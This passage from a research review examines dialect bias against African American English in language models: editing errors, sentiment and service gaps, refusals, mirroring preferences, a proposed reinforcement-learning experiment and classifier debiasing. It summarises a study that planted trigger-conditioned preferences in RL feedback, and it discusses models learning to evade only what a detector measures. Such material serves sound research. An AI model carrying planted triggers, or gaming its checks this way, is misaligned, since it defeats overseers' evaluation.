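They describe the models as silently "correcting" AAE, but they did not ask the models to edit anything. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, did test editing, though not of dialect, by having three commercial models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when the instructions allowed only grammar corrections, the models changed the meaning. One student had argued that America might not be ready for such cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude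 Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

If a model treats SAE as the only correct grammar, it could remove the dialect along with the errors when an AAE writer asks for a grammar check. Training against a biased toxicity classifier would probably make this worse, since an edit that kept "ain't nobody" could receive a lower reward than one that replaced it.

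### Poorer answers

A model that misreads a message is likely to answer it badly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested how the same six models read sentiment by having them label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. A model that responded only to content would give the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same label.

A translation error could also change the label. To reduce this problem, the researchers had Gemini translate the SAE version back into AAE. They kept only the tweets for which the model gave both AAE versions the same label and native speakers found the back-translation natural. They then calculated a measure called conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI):

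cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translated AAE label)

If 100 tweets pass both checks and the SAE version gets the same label as the AAE versions for 87 of them, cDGI is 0.87. Gemma 3 scored about 0.87. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.53, so its label for a tweet changed with the dialect almost half the time.

This measure doesn't show whether the AAE version gets the less favorable label. A separate sentiment classifier, which the researchers used to check the translations, gives some indication. It rated the SAE version more positively than the AAE original for 2,154 tweets and more negatively for 1,091. But Gemini may have softened some tweets in translation, which would produce the same pattern.

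Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, asked native speakers to judge whole replies. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo everyday messages in ten varieties of English, and speakers of each variety rated the replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to SAE and Standard British English, replies to the other eight varieties were, on average:

- 25% more demeaning
- 19% more stereotyping
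- 15% more condescending
- 9% worse at understanding the message

AAE only partly fit this pattern. Its speakers found the replies less natural and more condescending, but not more stereotyping, and they gave some of the lowest ratings for demeaning content. The messages were also not matched pairs, since the SAE ones came from Reddit, the Indian English ones from personal letters and the AAE ones from an existing dialect collection. A different group of people rated each variety. Some of the gap could therefore come from the topics or from how each group used the scales. The models tested are also old.

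Chatbot training can widen the gap in service even while it helps everyone. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The transcripts came from American, Indian and Nigerian players, and the models had to guess the word. Before chatbot training, they got about 5% to 8% right with all three groups. These are the gains from SFT for two models built on Mistral 7B, in percentage points:

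| Model after SFT | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

The largest gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to 17.1 points. Preference training changed the results much less than SFT did, which is consistent with the finding that open models lose much of their dialect matching before any reinforcement learning. The study didn't include AAE, and the games differed in content as well as dialect.

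Ryan and colleagues also report that the Starling reward model rated 99.4% of other countries less favorably than the United States, but the chatbot trained against it with reinforcement learning did not seem to pick up this bias. Perhaps few of the chatbot's training prompts led to opinions about countries. A dialect bias could affect the score of any reply, so it would have more opportunities to spread.

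*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* offers the most practical evidence. Its audit has five steps: choose a chatbot, collect realistic questions, rewrite them in several dialects, gather the replies, and grade how well they serve the user. The researchers recommend writing new questions because existing datasets can mix dialect with other differences. They criticize the tweet pairs that Hofmann, Xu, Kondapally and their colleagues used in the studies described earlier, because the crowdworkers who wrote the SAE versions often made them more formal. When the framework's researchers searched the pairs for common swear words, they found more in the AAE tweet than in its SAE version over 10% of the time. Some of the bias in those studies may therefore be a reaction to swearing or informality.

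They tested the framework on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts in six varieties of English. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than in SAE, and typing errors made the problem worse. Dropping the copula caused much of the problem. Rufus answered questions such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108 prompts). Without the "is", it failed 69% of the time (25 of 36) because it searched for other products instead of answering.

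The 36 prompts probably represent only about nine different sentences, because each appeared in four versions that differed in capitalization, punctuation and typing errors. Software also produced the dialect text. Still, the failure is easy to understand, because "This jacket machine washable?" looks like a list of search terms and Rufus apparently treated it as one. If so, the model failed to understand AAE rather than being hostile to it, which could happen without a toxicity score, but the user still gets no answer.

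### Refusals and warnings

None of these studies compares how often a chatbot refuses the same harmless request in AAE and in SAE. The closest measure in the Rufus audit is "unsureness", which covers requests for clarification and claims not to have some information. Rufus's responses showed significantly more unsureness for prompts in Indian and Singaporean English than for prompts in SAE, but not for prompts in AAE. Asking a user to clarify is also different from telling them their message is offensive.

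*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides a little more evidence. Gemini's safety filter blocked only 10 of the 17,495 AAE tweets that the researchers tried to translate, or 0.06%, mainly for sexual content involving minors or for violent insults. This suggests that the filter didn't treat AAE in general as unsafe. However, the researchers had no comparable set of tweets originally written in SAE, and a model may be more willing to translate a text than to answer it. In a later test of the models' own writing, the researchers excluded posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms because models often refuse or rewrite them. This would have removed harmless posts with reclaimed slurs, which toxicity classifiers are especially likely to misjudge.

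A biased classifier could cause wrongful refusals without any reinforcement learning if a developer used it to screen users' messages. Even a small difference in error rates can add up for a regular user. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages in AAE and 0.5% of those in SAE (these rates are invented). If the errors were independent, someone writing in AAE would have about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block in a conversation of 20 harmless messages, compared with about 10% for someone writing in SAE.

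Researchers could test this with tweets that contain harsh words but no hostile meaning. The three native speakers who checked the translations also marked such tweets, but the paper doesn't report their answers.

### Should a chatbot reply in the user's dialect?

A chatbot that mirrors its users' dialect could feel more familiar and spare them from switching to SAE, and some AAE speakers see it that way. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) collected comments from 498 Black Americans who use AAE. One said of an AAE chatbot that "Her answers felt more like me talking", and others found it more fun or easier to understand.

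Mirroring also requires a model that can write AAE convincingly. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), 228 Black Americans rated passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Each passage continued an interview, a tweet or a radio conversation. The table shows the average ratings for the AAE interviews, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

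| Statement | Human speaker | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains AAE features | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Sounds like something a Black American would say | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sounds like someone mocking AAE | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |
| I would be offended if a chatbot said this | −0.78 | −0.86 | −0.53 | −0.86 |

On average, the raters did not find the models' AAE mocking or offensive. But they noticed more AAE features in it than in real speech, so the models may have been overdoing the dialect. The models were also given two to five examples of authentic AAE, which a chatbot would not normally get. The models did less well at continuing tweets, where raters leaned slightly toward calling Llama 3's text mocking (0.14, compared with −0.79 for the human originals).

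One of the main objections to having a model mirror a user's dialect is that it may caricature the dialect. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) warn in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* that stereotyped AAE from a model can reinforce prejudice against the people who speak it. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style of each message, raters found that its replies were about 10% more stereotyping for the eight less prestigious varieties and showed 6% less understanding of the message. GPT-4's imitations showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's but were 14% more stereotyping. A model that writes a dialect more fluently may therefore also exaggerate it more.

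Some people object to a chatbot using AAE at all, even if it does so well. One participant in Basoah and colleagues' study disliked the idea "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Others thought AAE sounded unprofessional or out of place from a chatbot.

The same study measured how a chatbot's use of AAE affected trust. Participants watched short videos and answered difficult questions about them, with suggestions from two chatbots, one using AAE and the other SAE. The main analysis covers the roughly 400 people who recognized the AAE. They preferred the SAE chatbot overall (*d* = 0.44), trusted it slightly more (*d* = 0.19) and accepted slightly more of its suggestions (*d* = 0.12). They also found the SAE chatbot more satisfying and less frustrating. Accepting fewer suggestions isn't necessarily bad, since a chatbot can be wrong.

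*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in a much smaller group. Twelve students who regularly use AAE rated written conversations with chatbots in roles such as doctor and teacher. They rated the SAE version highest on every measure, especially trustworthiness and suitability for the role. They rated the heaviest AAE lowest, probably because the models had produced it mostly by adding phonetic respellings. In speech, however, the eight students who took part liked an African American voice, and rated it highest when it spoke SAE sentences. People may welcome some signs of a shared identity without wanting the chatbot to write in their dialect.

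Neither experiment tested mirroring. Participants in the video study clicked buttons and never wrote to the chatbot, so it used AAE without receiving any from them. In the student study, the researchers rewrote only the chatbot's lines in AAE. An AAE speaker might react differently to a chatbot that picked up the dialect during a conversation. The imitation test by Fleisig and colleagues comes closer to testing this, but it used old models and looked at one reply at a time.

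Many people want to choose which dialect an AI system writes in. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans how an AI system should write in various situations, and most answers favored either SAE or an option to switch between SAE and AAE. SAE was more popular for completing emails, while more people accepted automatic matching for text messages. Judging by the OLMo 2 results, an option to switch would have to tell the model to use AAE by name, not just to match the user's style.

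### When is a loss of dialect a harm?

If training makes a chatbot reply in AAE less often, its users may not mind, and some may be happier. The ratings that Fleisig and colleagues collected show that a chatbot's use of a dialect can be a poor predictor of how well it serves users. Before the replies were rated, the researchers counted how many of each message's dialect features GPT-3.5 kept in its reply.

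| Variety of the message | Features kept in the reply | Ratings for demeaning content |
|---|---|---|
| Indian English | 16% | Among the highest |
| Irish English | 4% | Among the lowest |
| AAE | 3% | Among the lowest |
| Jamaican English | 2% | Among the highest |

For SAE, the figure was 78%. Among the other varieties in the table, keeping more of the dialect was not associated with less demeaning replies.

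Losing a dialect matters more when the model is writing as the user. Someone who asks for advice may be content with an answer in SAE, but if the model finishes their text message in SAE, it changes how they sound to a friend. It also matters if the model can no longer write good AAE on request, because many people in the survey wanted that option.

The preference for SAE may reflect prejudice against AAE. One participant in the video study said that the AAE chatbot sounded as if it didn't know "how to speak proper English". Finch and colleagues suggest that people also expect SAE from technology because they have rarely encountered anything else in it, and that their preferences could change with experience. The possibility of such a change is a reason to keep asking AAE speakers what they want rather than to overrule them. Some participants already preferred the AAE chatbot, and training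 a model only on the majority's choice could take that option away.

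## How could the effect be measured?

The missing experiment described earlier would be most informative if it trained copies of one model against classifiers that differ only in their bias. The design below, including the numbers of runs, gap sizes and example prompts, is a proposal, not an established protocol.

### The training runs

Every run starts from the same model and uses the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps. Only the reward differs.

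| Run | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 1 minus the toxicity score of a classifier that over-flags AAE | Shows the effect in question |
| Corrected | The same, after removing the classifier's dialect gap | Shows what toxicity training does without the bias |
| Unrelated | A point for something a program can check, such as using a requested word | Shows what reinforcement learning does by itself |
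| Set gap | The corrected reward, minus a fixed amount for every AAE reply | Shows how the effect grows with the bias |

The training prompts should all be provocative, such as a request for a quarrel between neighbors. Requests for recipes and bedtime stories should appear only in the test, so if the model uses less AAE in them after training, the effect must have spread from the provocative prompts.

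The classifier has to stay the same throughout, which would rule out Perspective even if it weren't closing. Hartmann and colleagues report that one of its unannounced updates changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a model could have earned a good score despite insults later in a long reply. Researchers can avoid unannounced updates by keeping one version of an open classifier such as Detoxify.

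For the corrected run, Fein and colleagues describe a way to adjust a reward model's scores from inside the model, without changing the reinforcement learning. Whatever the method, the corrected classifier should give both texts in a harmless matched pair about the same score and still catch real abuse in both dialects. If the correction made the classifier lenient in general, the biased and corrected runs would differ in more than dialect bias.

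The unrelated reward matters because Koller found that a model's language can drift even when the reward doesn't depend on that language. Giving every reply the same score would not work, since the model would have nothing to learn.

The set-gap runs have a partial precedent in *Optimus* (2025), a method for keeping chatbots from becoming toxic during fine-tuning. Its developers lowered a classifier's recall (the share of toxic text it catches) to between 15% and 45% for one type of toxicity at a time, to see how much bias the method could tolerate. For dialect, gaps of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would cover a realistic range. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective gave AAE tweets an average score of 0.36 and white-aligned tweets 0.26, although those tweets also differed in content.

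The odds formula predicts the results on the training prompts. If the model starts out using AAE in half its replies and β is 0.1, the four gaps should reduce that share to 38%, 27%, 12% and 2%. The algorithm must not divide rewards by their spread within a group, as GRPO usually does, because small and large gaps would then have similar effects on training.

Testing the seven rewards with three values of β (0.1, 0.3 and 1) and five random seeds would take 105 runs. That is a lot, but Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) trained 100 models on each of two datasets to study a similar question in *Behavioral Canaries*. They planted a stylistic preference in the feedback used for reinforcement learning, so that it favored replies with an odd marker, such as a string of emojis, whenever a document contained a certain trigger. Half of the models had access to the documents.

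When 1% of the examples carried the planted preference, a test of the finished models identified 67% of the affected models on one dataset and 60% on the other, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The models learned a weakened form of the preference, so a comparison of a single pair of runs could easily have missed it. A dialect penalty that applies to every AAE reply should have a stronger effect. Twenty runs, ten biased and ten corrected, could be enough for a first study at a β of 0.1.

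### A model that still uses the dialect

Most finished open chatbots use so little AAE that a further fall would be very hard to detect. *DiaLLM* suggests that SFT on example replies in AAE could produce a better starting model. It first continued the pretraining of three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, but dialect features remained nearly absent from the models' replies. The features appeared only after SFT on example replies in the target dialect.

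For this experiment, AAE speakers should write the example replies. *DiaLLM* used the rule-based program Multi-VALUE instead, and a model trained that way may learn patterns specific to the program along with the dialect. A reasonable target would be for the model to use AAE in half of its replies to AAE users and in 10% of its replies to everyone else. Replies to the same prompt should vary in dialect, because reinforcement learning compares them with one another. At a 10% rate, 57% of groups of eight replies would include at least one in AAE.

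A dialect learned from a few thousand recent examples may be easier to remove than one learned in pretraining. Some runs should therefore start from a pretrained model without SFT. One candidate is the pretrained OLMo 2 model that matched AAE tweets in two of three prompt formats.

Before measuring anything, researchers should check that they are testing the model they trained. Han found that the software running one model had silently ignored the adapter, a small set of parameters that held everything the model had learned. The token probabilities with and without the adapter were identical to five decimal places. In a dialect experiment, that mistake would make the biased classifier look harmless.

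### Comparing models that are equally toxic

Some runs will remove abuse faster than others. If the model from the biased run uses less AAE than the one from the corrected run, the reason might be that its training reduced toxicity more. Researchers should therefore save each model at many points during training and compare versions that are equally toxic. *RL-IF* compared the fluency of two trained models this way.

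AAE speakers should judge toxicity, because a biased classifier would count a loss of AAE as an improvement. If both models are abusive in 5% of replies, estimating the difference to within two percentage points takes about 900 rated replies per model. Welbl and colleagues used their raters more efficiently by oversampling texts with high Perspective scores and then weighting the ratings to correct for it.

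The raters also need to know who is supposed to be speaking. Welbl and colleagues argue that because a language model has no identity, it should not use reclaimed slurs, even where members of the targeted group safely can. They acknowledge that this is the wrong approach for some applications, and dialogue in a story may be one of them. Unless the instructions distinguish the chatbot's own voice from a character's, raters will probably apply different standards.

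Matching on toxicity can create a new problem by pairing an early version of one model with a late version of another. A graph of AAE use against toxicity throughout training would show whether the result depends on the point chosen. The unrelated reward does not encourage lower toxicity, so those runs need to be compared another way, such as at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

### What to measure

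Each of the four outcomes needs its own test, using both provocative prompts like those in training and harmless ones, because only the harmless prompts can show whether the effect has spread.

| Outcome | What to measure | Provocative example | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default use | AAE features in replies to SAE prompts | A quarrel between roommates | A bedtime story about a fox |
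| Mirroring | AAE features in replies to the same request in AAE and in SAE | Advice on answering a rude text message | A recipe for cornbread |
| Competence | AAE speakers' ratings of AAE written on request, and questions about meaning | An angry monologue | A birthday toast |
| Service | Errors, refusals and warnings after the same request in AAE and in SAE | Help reporting a threat | Help with a tax form |

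For default use and mirroring, researchers should use the density measure described earlier, so that shorter replies or less dialogue are not mistaken for a loss of dialect. The convergence ratio can summarize mirroring, but they should also report the rates after AAE and SAE requests separately, because a judge that ignores the prompt could lower both rates.

The questions about meaning should use forms that SAE speakers tend to misread. For example, the annotation guide that Fleisig and colleagues used includes "They been left" to illustrate the "been" that places an event in the distant past. A model that takes the sentence to mean "they have been left" has misunderstood it.

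Graders who rate service should see the reply and the content of the request but not the request's dialect, because their own attitudes toward AAE could affect the grades. The conditional consistency measure described earlier could also help separate the model's reaction to dialect from errors in translating the requests.

Counting features in sampled replies will miss small changes in rare behavior. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the probability of the planted marker at a fixed point in an answer. The equivalent for dialect is to take pairs of human-written replies with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in SAE, and calculate how much training changed the odds of the model writing one rather than the other.

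Dividing the change in the natural logarithm of the odds of AAE on harmless prompts by the change on provocative ones gives a simple measure of spread. If training lowers the log odds by 0.5 on harmless prompts and by 2 on provocative ones, a quarter of the effect has spread. A model that used AAE half the time on both kinds of prompt before training would then use it 38% of the time on harmless prompts and 12% of the time on provocative ones.

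### How many replies and how many runs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models use a feature where they could. The number of opportunities needed from each model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a rate of 2% from one of 1% would take 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 opportunities per model. Detecting a fall in mirroring from 50% to 40% would take only about 380. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers a calculation of this kind.

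These figures assume that each opportunity is independent of the others, which is unrealistic. A reply that says "ain't" once is likely to say it again. If each reply contains m opportunities and ρ is the correlation between them, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five opportunities per reply, telling 2% from 1% would take:

| Correlation within a reply | Opportunities per model | Replies per model |
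|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,300 | 460 |
| 0.2 | 4,200 | 830 |
| 0.5 | 6,900 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 11,600 | 2,300 |

Replies to the same prompt also resemble one another, and *evalci*'s documentation warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate the standard error by 40% to 60%. That paper estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their rewordings, and the same method would work for prompts here.

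Sampling more replies from each model can't make up for too few training runs. In the preference-training experiment in *Answering in the User's Variety*, four runs of the same recipe improved dialect matching by between 0.023 and 0.090. A standard 95% interval for the mean gain, treating each run as one observation, goes from about −0.01 to 0.09. Because all four runs improved, the direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. Researchers who compared one run using the biased classifier with one using a corrected classifier could mistake this kind of variation for an effect of the classifier.

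With seven rewards, three values of β and four outcomes, some comparisons will look significant by chance. The researchers should choose one main comparison before training starts, and the natural choice is to compare AAE use on harmless prompts between the biased and corrected runs. They can adjust the other comparisons for multiple testing with a standard method such as Holm's.

Researchers should also decide in advance how small a change must be to count as negligible, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the study was too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such limits. It also compares two batches of replies from the same model, where any difference must be a false alarm. The earlier method it adapts also included cases with a known effect. Here, the run with a gap of 0.4 could serve as such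 a case.

### Why perplexity can miss the loss

Much of the older evidence relies on perplexity on AAE text, which takes little compute to measure. But a model can nearly stop writing AAE while its perplexity on AAE hardly changes. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a simple filter that samples a text from the model and checks it with a classifier. The filter accepts every text that passes and accepts a flagged text with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it samples again.

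The filtered system gives every text at least ε times its original probability. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) therefore rises by at most:

−ln(ε) / n

Suppose the classifier flags every AAE text and nothing else, and ε is 0.1. The odds of AAE fall tenfold, so a system that wrote AAE 10% of the time now writes it 1.1% of the time. On texts of 20 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 2.30/20, or 0.115, which is a 12% increase in perplexity. On texts of 100 tokens, perplexity rises by at most 2.3%.

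A harsher filter is almost as hard to detect from perplexity. With an ε of 0.0001, AAE falls from 10% of texts to about 0.001%, yet perplexity on 100-token AAE texts rises by less than 10%. The filter lowers the probability of each AAE text once, and perplexity averages that reduction over all the tokens. The limit does not apply to a filter that rejects every AAE text, because ε would then be zero.

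The same reasoning applies to the ideal policy in the odds formula. If every AAE reply scores δ below all other replies, which share the same score, the loss per token on an n-token AAE reply rises by at most δ/(βn). If δ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, AAE falls from 10% of replies to 0.55%, while perplexity on 100-token AAE replies rises by at most about 3%. Real training changes the model in messier ways and could raise perplexity further.

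So a large rise in perplexity on AAE is a warning sign, but a small one doesn't show that the model is still as likely to write AAE. Summing the change in log probability over a whole reply, as in the comparison of matched replies above, avoids this problem, because with an ε of 0.1 the log odds of AAE fall by 2.3 however long the reply is.

### Faulty detectors

Software that counts dialect features makes many mistakes on ordinary chatbot replies. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, a panel of annotators checked 10 places where the detectors had flagged AAE in replies from models that had not been asked for it. The panel confirmed six, including all four cases of "ain't" but none of the four flagged as multiple negation. On real users' messages to a chatbot, it confirmed only 3 of 13 detections.

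These samples are tiny, but errors at such rates would distort the results. Suppose a detector flags AAE in 2% of places and 60% of those flags are correct. If training eliminated AAE completely, the detector would still flag 0.8% of places, so the complete loss would look like a 60% drop. False alarms also make small changes harder to detect. If the detector wrongly flags 0.9% of SAE forms, distinguishing an AAE rate of 2% from one of 1% takes about 3,700 independent opportunities instead of 2,300.

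Kou and colleagues argue that false alarms cancel out when researchers subtract the rate after SAE requests from the rate after AAE requests. The argument is reasonable for mirroring but doesn't work for comparing default use before and after training, because training could change how often the model writes text that causes false alarms, such as computer code.

Detectors can also miss features. Kou and colleagues' detector for a dropped copula found only 23% of the cases that Multi-VALUE had created, and the one for a missing "-s" found 52%. Both features are important in AAE, but the researchers left them out. A study that does this can't show whether training removed them.

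A language model can also label features. Finch and colleagues had one translate each sentence into SAE and then name the feature behind every change. However, they told the model that the sentence was in AAE, which could lead it to find AAE features in ordinary SAE. They tested the method on sentences from linguistics publications and teaching materials, where the features are probably clearer than in a chatbot's reply.

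Whichever tool the researchers use, AAE speakers should check a random sample of its decisions, including passages where it found no AAE features, without knowing which model wrote the text. The annotation guide from Fleisig and colleagues would suit this check because it covers habitual "be", the dropped copula ("She tall") and the missing "-s" ("He eat").

The set-gap runs must not use the same detector to apply the penalty and to measure the result. The model could learn to avoid only the features that the detector recognizes, and the detector would then find no dialect even if other dialect features remained. In *DiaLLM*, the classifier that supplied GRPO's reward detected more dialect features in GRPO's output than in that of any other method tested. But a separate linguistic analysis found the fewest dialect markers in GRPO's output for two of the three model families, and a language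 model judge rated GRPO's replies the least dialectal.

In Han's Korean experiment, described earlier, most of the apparent gain disappeared once the software could no longer produce the scored words, but three measures that didn't depend on the word list hardly changed. The set-gap runs could split the list of AAE features, using one half for the penalty and the other half for the measurement. Speakers' judgments could provide a further check.

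### Dialect written by software

Real AAE prompts are rare, so researchers will be tempted to generate them with software. Kou and colleagues estimate that only about 200 of the 162,842 opening messages (0.12%) in a large public collection of English chatbot conversations contain one of the AAE features they checked.

Using software to write the dialect samples could bias the result in either direction. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier work in which models reacted less strongly to artificial AAE than to the real dialect. But the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested consistently penalized AAE only when software had written it. A classifier that penalizes such text might be reacting to awkward sentences, in which case a model trained against it would learn to avoid awkwardness rather than AAE.

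Even small changes can produce text that speakers reject. *DialectGen* (2025), a test of how image and video generators handle dialects, replaced a single word in each SAE prompt with a dialect equivalent. Two speakers of the dialect then checked whether each new prompt made sense, kept its meaning and was unambiguous. The researchers discarded 35.9% of the prompts based on these checks.

The safest course is to pay AAE speakers to write the requests and the matched replies, and to have other speakers check them. Adding a smaller set of software translations could show whether the results differ between human-written and software-translated AAE, and would make the study comparable with earlier ones.

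### Topic, formality and spelling

Using human-written text reintroduces the problem of separating dialect from content. AAE and SAE tweets are often about different things, so a model that learned to avoid certain topics could seem to have lost the dialect. Matching requests for content removes this difference from the prompts, but the topics of the model's responses can still differ. Asking for specific content, such as a message telling a friend that the bus is late, reduces that variation.

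Formality is harder to separate from dialect because toxicity training may discourage informal writing in general. The tests should include informal SAE, with contractions and slang but no AAE features. They should also cover SAE with typos, in case the classifier penalizes unfamiliar spelling, and another stigmatized dialect, such as Appalachian English. If all of them decline as much as AAE does, a specific bias against AAE is not the best explanation, although AAE speakers would still be worse off.

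### What the results would mean

The patterns below assume models that are equally toxic wherever the rewards allow it. Several could occur together.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| On harmless prompts, AAE falls in the biased runs but not in the corrected or unrelated ones, and falls further as the set gap grows | The classifier's dialect bias spreads to unrelated writing |
| AAE falls in the biased runs, but only on provocative prompts | The model learns the penalty, but it does not spread |
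| AAE falls equally in the biased and corrected runs, but not in the unrelated ones | Toxicity training discourages AAE for another reason, or the correction left some bias in place |
| AAE falls equally in all the runs | Reinforcement learning itself, or a drift toward the model's most common style, causes the loss |
| Informal SAE falls as much as AAE | The model has become more formal in general |
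| AAE falls with a set gap of 0.4 but not in the biased runs | The process is real, but this classifier's bias is too weak to cause it at the β used |
| Default use and mirroring fall, but speakers still rate AAE written on request as good | The model's habits have changed, while its ability remains |
| The model's own use of AAE stays the same, but AAE users get more refusals in the biased runs | The model has learned to treat AAE in a prompt as a sign of trouble |
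| Nothing changes, even with a set gap of 0.4 | The experiment was probably too weak to detect an effect, so it can't show that the classifier is harmless |

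## How can the bias be reduced?

A developer can correct the classifier, constrain the reward, add preference pairs that favor dialect, or steer the model's activations while it writes. None of the results below come from a model trained by reinforcement learning against a biased toxicity classifier. Correcting training labels and teaching a classifier to recognize AAE have improved only the classifiers' own scores. Preference pairs and activation steering have changed how language models write, but the pairs were used in DPO rather than reinforcement learning, and steering is applied after training.

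### Correcting the classifier

Toxicity classifiers learn to penalize AAE partly because people labeled harmless AAE as toxic. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared correcting those labels with changing how the classifier is trained while keeping the labels. They used about 86,000 tweets from the Founta dataset and built their classifier on the language model RoBERTa-large.

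One automatic method trains two models together. A simple model receives only the estimated probability of each dialect, while the full classifier receives the tweet. Because the simple model already accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, training encourages the full classifier to learn from other features. The researchers discard the simple model after training. Another method, data filtering, trains the classifier on only a third of the tweets, such as those whose labels are hardest to learn.

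To correct the labels, the researchers had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English. If people had labeled a tweet toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, the researchers changed the tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%.

| Training | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | F1 for toxic tweets | Tweets by Black authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
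|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Two models together | 16.1% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 92.6 | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 91.6 | 10.6% | 6.9% |

F1 combines the share of toxic tweets a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The last two columns come from a separate sample of 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race.

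Correcting the labels worked best, but on AAE tweets it beat the best filter by only one percentage point. Its advantage is clearer in the separate sample, where it reduced the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 points to 3.7, while the filter left it at 5.3. The small drop in F1 may not be a real loss, because the test labels contain the same kinds of mistakes, so a classifier that correctly accepts a mislabeled AAE tweet is marked wrong.

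Zhou and colleagues warn against using their translation method in real applications, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average, so the method may have relabeled some real abuse as harmless. They recommend having people write the translations and recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets.

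Making a classifier ignore particular words can reduce its accuracy more. When the researchers used the two-model method on swear words, the classifier flagged 43.7% of harmless tweets containing them, down from 64.7%, but its overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

Reducing false flags doesn't guarantee a smaller reward gap, and even a much smaller gap can suppress the dialect. Suppose a correction halves the gap from 0.2 to 0.1. At a β of 0.1, the odds formula predicts that AAE would fall from 10% of replies to 3.9%, a loss of more than half. Without the correction, it would fall to 1.5%.

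Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, kept the original labels and also trained the classifier to recognize AAE. They hoped this would make it less likely to classify features of the dialect as offensive. They used about 45,000 online posts that people had labeled for offensiveness and four related properties, such as whether a post was lewd or targeted a social group. The posts had no dialect labels, so the researchers added them using another classifier, which was about 78% accurate on a balanced set of tweets.

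A model trained on offensiveness alone wrongly flagged 37.2% of the inoffensive AAE posts, and adding the dialect task reduced this only slightly, to 35.4%. Training on all five properties without the dialect task did better, at 33.1%, but adding dialect to those five raised the rate to 35.3%. Even the best of these classifiers wrongly flagged AAE posts almost twice as often as other posts (33.1% versus 18.1%).

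The weak result isn't surprising, because training a classifier to recognize AAE doesn't teach it to ignore the dialect when rating offensiveness. If the people who labeled the posts flagged AAE as offensive too often, recognizing the dialect could even help the classifier reproduce their mistakes.

### Constraining the reward

A developer can also build a fairness requirement into the training of a reward model. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) divide preference pairs into groups by a sensitive attribute such as gender. For each group i, let qᵢ be the average probability that the reward model gives to the reply people preferred. One version of the requirement, called demographic parity, limits the difference between any two groups to a small tolerance γ:

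|qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ γ

During training, the researchers add a penalty to the usual loss whenever the groups differ by more than the tolerance. The penalty's weight increases as long as the difference remains too large.

The researchers trained the reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset that records people's demographic characteristics. They then tested three small models on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, some of which can't be answered from the information given. On those questions, demographic parity reduced the bias score of Google's Gemma 2 from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. The other two models' bias scores started between 11 and 12 and fell to about 9.

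In another test, the reward model picked the best of ten replies, and the chosen replies had lower toxicity scores. Those scores came from a version of Detoxify, so choosing replies with less African American English could also have lowered them. The tests covered demographic groups, not dialects.

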